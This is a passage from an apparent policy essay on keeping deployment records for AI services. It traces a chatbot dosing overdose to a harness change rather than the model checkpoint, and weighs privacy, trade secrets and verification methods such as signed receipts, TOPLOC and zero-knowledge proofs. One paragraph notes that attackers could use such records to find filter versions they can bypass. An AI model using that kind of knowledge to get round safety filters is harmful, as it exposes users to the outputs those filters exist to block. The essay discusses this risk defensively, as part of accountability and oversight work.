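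Such reports would still be necessary with automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of technical faults in AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the faults. Monitoring software would probably miss a larger share of harms like the overdose, which happened in a kitchen some time after a reply that looked ordinary.

### From a complaint to a rate

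Suppose Robin's owner and the AI company had both kept such a record. After his daughter comes home, the father opens the conversation and presses "report" under the reply that gave 10 millilitres. His report includes the response ID and the time, 18:42.

The chain's log links the ID to version 4.2 of its harness and to the AI company's request number. The AI company looks up that number and finds that the new Harbor 3 checkpoint answered. So far, the new checkpoint appears to be the cause, with 15 reported overdoses per million conversations against 5 for the old one.

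But the chain's list shows that it released harness 4.2 a few days before the AI company began moving traffic to the new checkpoint. Harness 4.2 kept only the last six messages of a conversation instead of the last twenty. The investigator therefore sorts all 48 reported overdoses by both checkpoint and harness version.

| Checkpoint | Harness | Conversations | Reported overdoses | Rate per million |
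|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4.1 | 5,500,000 | 22 | 4.0 |
| Old | 4.2 | 500,000 | 8 | 16.0 |
| New | 4.1 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 4.2 | 1,100,000 | 18 | 16.4 |

The two checkpoints have almost the same rate with harness 4.2, but the old checkpoint's rate is four times as high with harness 4.2 as with 4.1. The new checkpoint had looked dangerous because it nearly always ran with the new harness. The investigator also checks the mix of questions and finds that in every row about one conversation in 20 concerns a dose, so a rush of worried parents can't explain the difference.

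She then reads the father's conversation. He mentioned his daughter's weight eight messages before he asked about the syrup, so harness 4.2 had removed it. She can replay the conversation with each harness to confirm that the missing weight led to the 10.

Neither company could have worked this out alone. The AI company would have seen 15 against 5 and withdrawn its new checkpoint, but the overdoses would have continued. The chain would have known about its harness but not the rollout, and might have blamed the AI company.

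Because the count in the second row is only 8, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 32 per million, so the new checkpoint might still be somewhat better or worse than the old one. The calculation also assumes that people were equally likely to report an overdose in every row. If the "report" button first appeared in harness 4.2, the investigator would have to redo the calculation with harms recorded some other way, such as hospital admissions.

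### Who can see which fields

Most readers don't need most of the record. Regulators need to compare configurations across companies, while investigators need every detail of a few configurations.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Investigator of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | Codes, dates and the layer that changed | All fields | All fields for the configurations involved |
| Instructions | Text, if the company publishes it | Text on request | Text |
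| Author and approver | Role | Role | Name |
| Exposure | Approximate share of use | Exact counts | Exact counts for the configurations compared |
| Incidents | Rates in broad bands | Each report, without the conversation | The conversation, with the user's consent or a court order |
| Weights | No access | No access | Supervised runs |

The person harmed should have a right to the configuration codes for the replies she received, even if she has no right to know what the codes stand for. The woman who talked to GPT-4o on the night of April 27 could then have learned whether the system prompt changed during her conversation. Two families could also find out, before either hired a lawyer, whether they had used the same configuration.

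The public column deliberately includes few details, but outsiders could have used it to answer several questions they spent weeks on. Users of Claude Code would have seen that the harness changed on March 26, which is a more useful lead than a general impression that Claude seems worse. If xAI had shared the secret number it used in the hash, journalists could have hashed the Grok instructions on GitHub and compared the result with the recorded hash to check whether they matched the ones in use.

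### Objections to keeping the record

Conversations with a pharmacy's chatbot are close to medical records, and keeping them all for years would endanger the people in them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can recover sensitive information even from data that a company has stripped of names. But most of the deployment record describes the company's systems, not its users, so the company can delete a conversation on its usual schedule and keep only the link between the response ID and the configuration. If each link takes 32 bytes, a service that sends a billion replies a day needs less than 12 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive.

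That would let an investigator identify the configuration even after the company has deleted the conversation. But unless the father kept a copy, the investigator won't know what to send it when testing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent makes financial decisions, and the same reasoning would cover dosing advice. The company should also merge small groups in the exposure counts, because a row with three users in a small country could identify them.

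Companies will object that the record contains trade secrets, and some of it does. Exposure counts would show competitors how many people use Robin, and rollout dates would show how the AI company tests its products. Incident figures could also reveal usage, since 18 incidents at a rate of 16.4 per million conversations means about 1.1 million conversations, so the public column has only broad bands. Regulators can protect the rest with made-up codes like the ones NHTSA uses for individual cars. The case for keeping instructions secret is weaker, because Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its apps.

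Attackers could also use the record to find out which countries still had a version of a filter they knew how to bypass. A company could reduce this risk by identifying filter versions with codes that reveal nothing about the filter, and by delaying publication of changes to its defences until it had withdrawn the old version. Total secrecy would add little protection, because an attacker can already detect many changes by sending the model the letter "x" every hour, which costs 14 cents a year. The private part of the record is a more serious worry because it would put a company's instructions, filters and known failures in one place. The company should therefore store those files separately from the list that refers to them.

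An investigator may have too few conversations to compare exact configurations, but can compare one component at a time. If a company runs ten experiments at once, each with two options, it has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ configurations. Ten million conversations would give each configuration fewer than 10,000 on average, while distinguishing 15 overdoses per million conversations from 5 per million takes about 800,000 conversations in each group. If the company assigned users at random in every experiment, each option has about 5 million conversations, and the options in the other nine experiments are spread evenly across both groups.

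This works less well when changes are harmful only in combination. OpenAI thought each of its changes to GPT-4o had looked beneficial on its own. An investigator can't test every possible combination of changes, but can test suspicious pairs, each of which would still have about 2.5 million conversations. Companies could make investigations easier by running fewer experiments on products where mistakes can be fatal.

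Legal exposure is probably the objection that companies take most seriously. A clear record that one configuration tripled the overdose rate would be strong evidence for the family's lawyer. Ezell and colleagues think that uncertainty about liability already discourages reporting. The record can also help a defendant. In the worked example it clears the AI company, and Anthropic used its logs to show one unhappy customer that a lower effort setting hadn't caused the problem. Still, companies at fault would lose more cases, and it would be odd to design the record to prevent that. A law requiring every company to keep such records would at least stop the careful ones from being worse off than their rivals. It could also partly protect engineers' opinions about the cause, so that they write them down, while leaving the configuration and exposure data available to the courts.

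A small business can't do what OpenAI does and mostly doesn't need to. For each reply, a local pharmacy with one part-time programmer would have to store the provider's request number, its own code version and its prompt version. Version control software, which programmers already use, supplies the last two. The provider would keep everything else, including the exposure counts for its own layers. Sidhu and colleagues recommend matching monitoring to risk, so a chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours could do without most of this.

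Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download Llama, change it and run it, and Meta has no way to count the conversations. When a company hosts the model, that company should keep the record. Open weights make these records easier to check, since anybody can calculate the fingerprint of a public checkpoint and compare it with the host's entry. A host that fine-tunes the model should also list the fingerprint of the original, so that investigators can connect harms from different descendants of one model. Nobody will get useful records from people who run a model on their own computers, especially those who use it to commit crimes. Regulators could therefore learn the incident rate for Llama at a particular host, but not for Llama as a whole.

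### Showing that the record is true

All of this depends on the provider accurately recording what it ran. The simplest safeguard is for the provider to send a signed receipt with each reply. The receipt contains the response ID, the configuration ID, the time and a hash of the text, signed with the provider's secret key. This costs almost nothing. If the provider later claimed that a different configuration had produced the reply the father received, he could show the receipt and anyone could check the signature.

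A receipt can't prove that a company's account is true, but it is useful because it commits the company to that account before anyone knows it will matter. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses receipts for a good reason, which is that customers want to detect cheating by the same company that issues them. But none of the main cases seems to have involved a company falsifying its logs. In most, the company didn't know what was wrong or didn't tell anyone.

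Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Some chips can run a model in a sealed area and sign a statement of which software and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia GPU. With 64 requests at a time, tokens per second fell by less than 3%, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive. They see adoption by providers as the main obstacle. Customers also have to trust the chipmaker. Song notes that this method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses.

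An auditor who has the weights can check the computation itself. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. As the model writes a reply, the provider looks at the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces. It does this for the prompt and then once every 32 tokens.
2. It picks out the 128 largest numbers, because rounding differences between chips affect them least.
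3. It stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes.
4. The auditor runs the finished text through the same model and checks whether the large numbers nearly match.

A 1,000-token reply needs about 8 kilobytes. In tests on three open models, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Checking is much faster than generating because the auditor already has the whole text and can process it in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model on many different people's computers and used the method to check their work. It reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. Checking only a random sample reduces the computation further.

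This check would have missed the token selection bug that affected Claude in August 2025. The bug occurred after the model's last layer, so the numbers it compares would have matched even when the software dropped the best token. The INTELLECT-2 team tests sampling separately. Ordinary customers of a closed model also can't run the check, because it requires the weights, but a regulator's auditor could run it on the provider's premises.

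A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains. The provider would publish a fingerprint of its weights once. For a disputed reply, it would then prove that a model with that fingerprint produced the text. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chipmaker.

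Cryptographic proofs of inference can take a long time to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and about 2.4 seconds to check it. The paper's own method needs only 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation, but each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the model's weights, which the owner of a closed model might not want to reveal.

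*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computation of all 4,096 tokens of a sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. They also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding isn't exact enough to prove. That version's top choice of token matches the original's 86.3% of the time, so a provider would have to serve the whole-number version for the proofs to cover what customers received.

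Anthropic has built FlashProve, a system that hides the weights. According to Solberg, its default proof covers one token and doesn't check sampling, so it would be little help with the father's reply, where random sampling determined whether the answer was 5 or 10. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal server takes to read the same input.

Song's own system comes closest to what a deployment record needs. A single published code covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The provider serves the model in the usual way, and a proof afterwards checks random pieces of the computation. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would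 make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

At 6.4 cents per reply, proving a million replies would cost $64,000, so no provider is going to prove them all. Random checks can be much cheaper. If a fault affects 0.8% of replies, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, about 375 checks would cost $24 and have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The provider must not know in advance which replies the auditor will pick, and it must keep the data needed to prove any reply.

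Such checks can catch honest mistakes as well as fraud. Anthropic's misconfigured TPU servers weren't doing the computation the company believed they were, so an attempt to prove that one of their corrupted replies came from that computation would probably have failed. A proof wouldn't have caught the Claude Code bug, because the harness was running its code as written.

Proofs about single replies also can't show that the exposure counts are right. A provider could make a bad configuration look safer by claiming that the configuration had handled twice as many conversations as it did. Auditors could compare the counts with customers' bills, which providers have good reason to get right. To keep replies from being left out, the provider could publish a daily code calculated from all of that day's receipts, and the father could check that his was among them.
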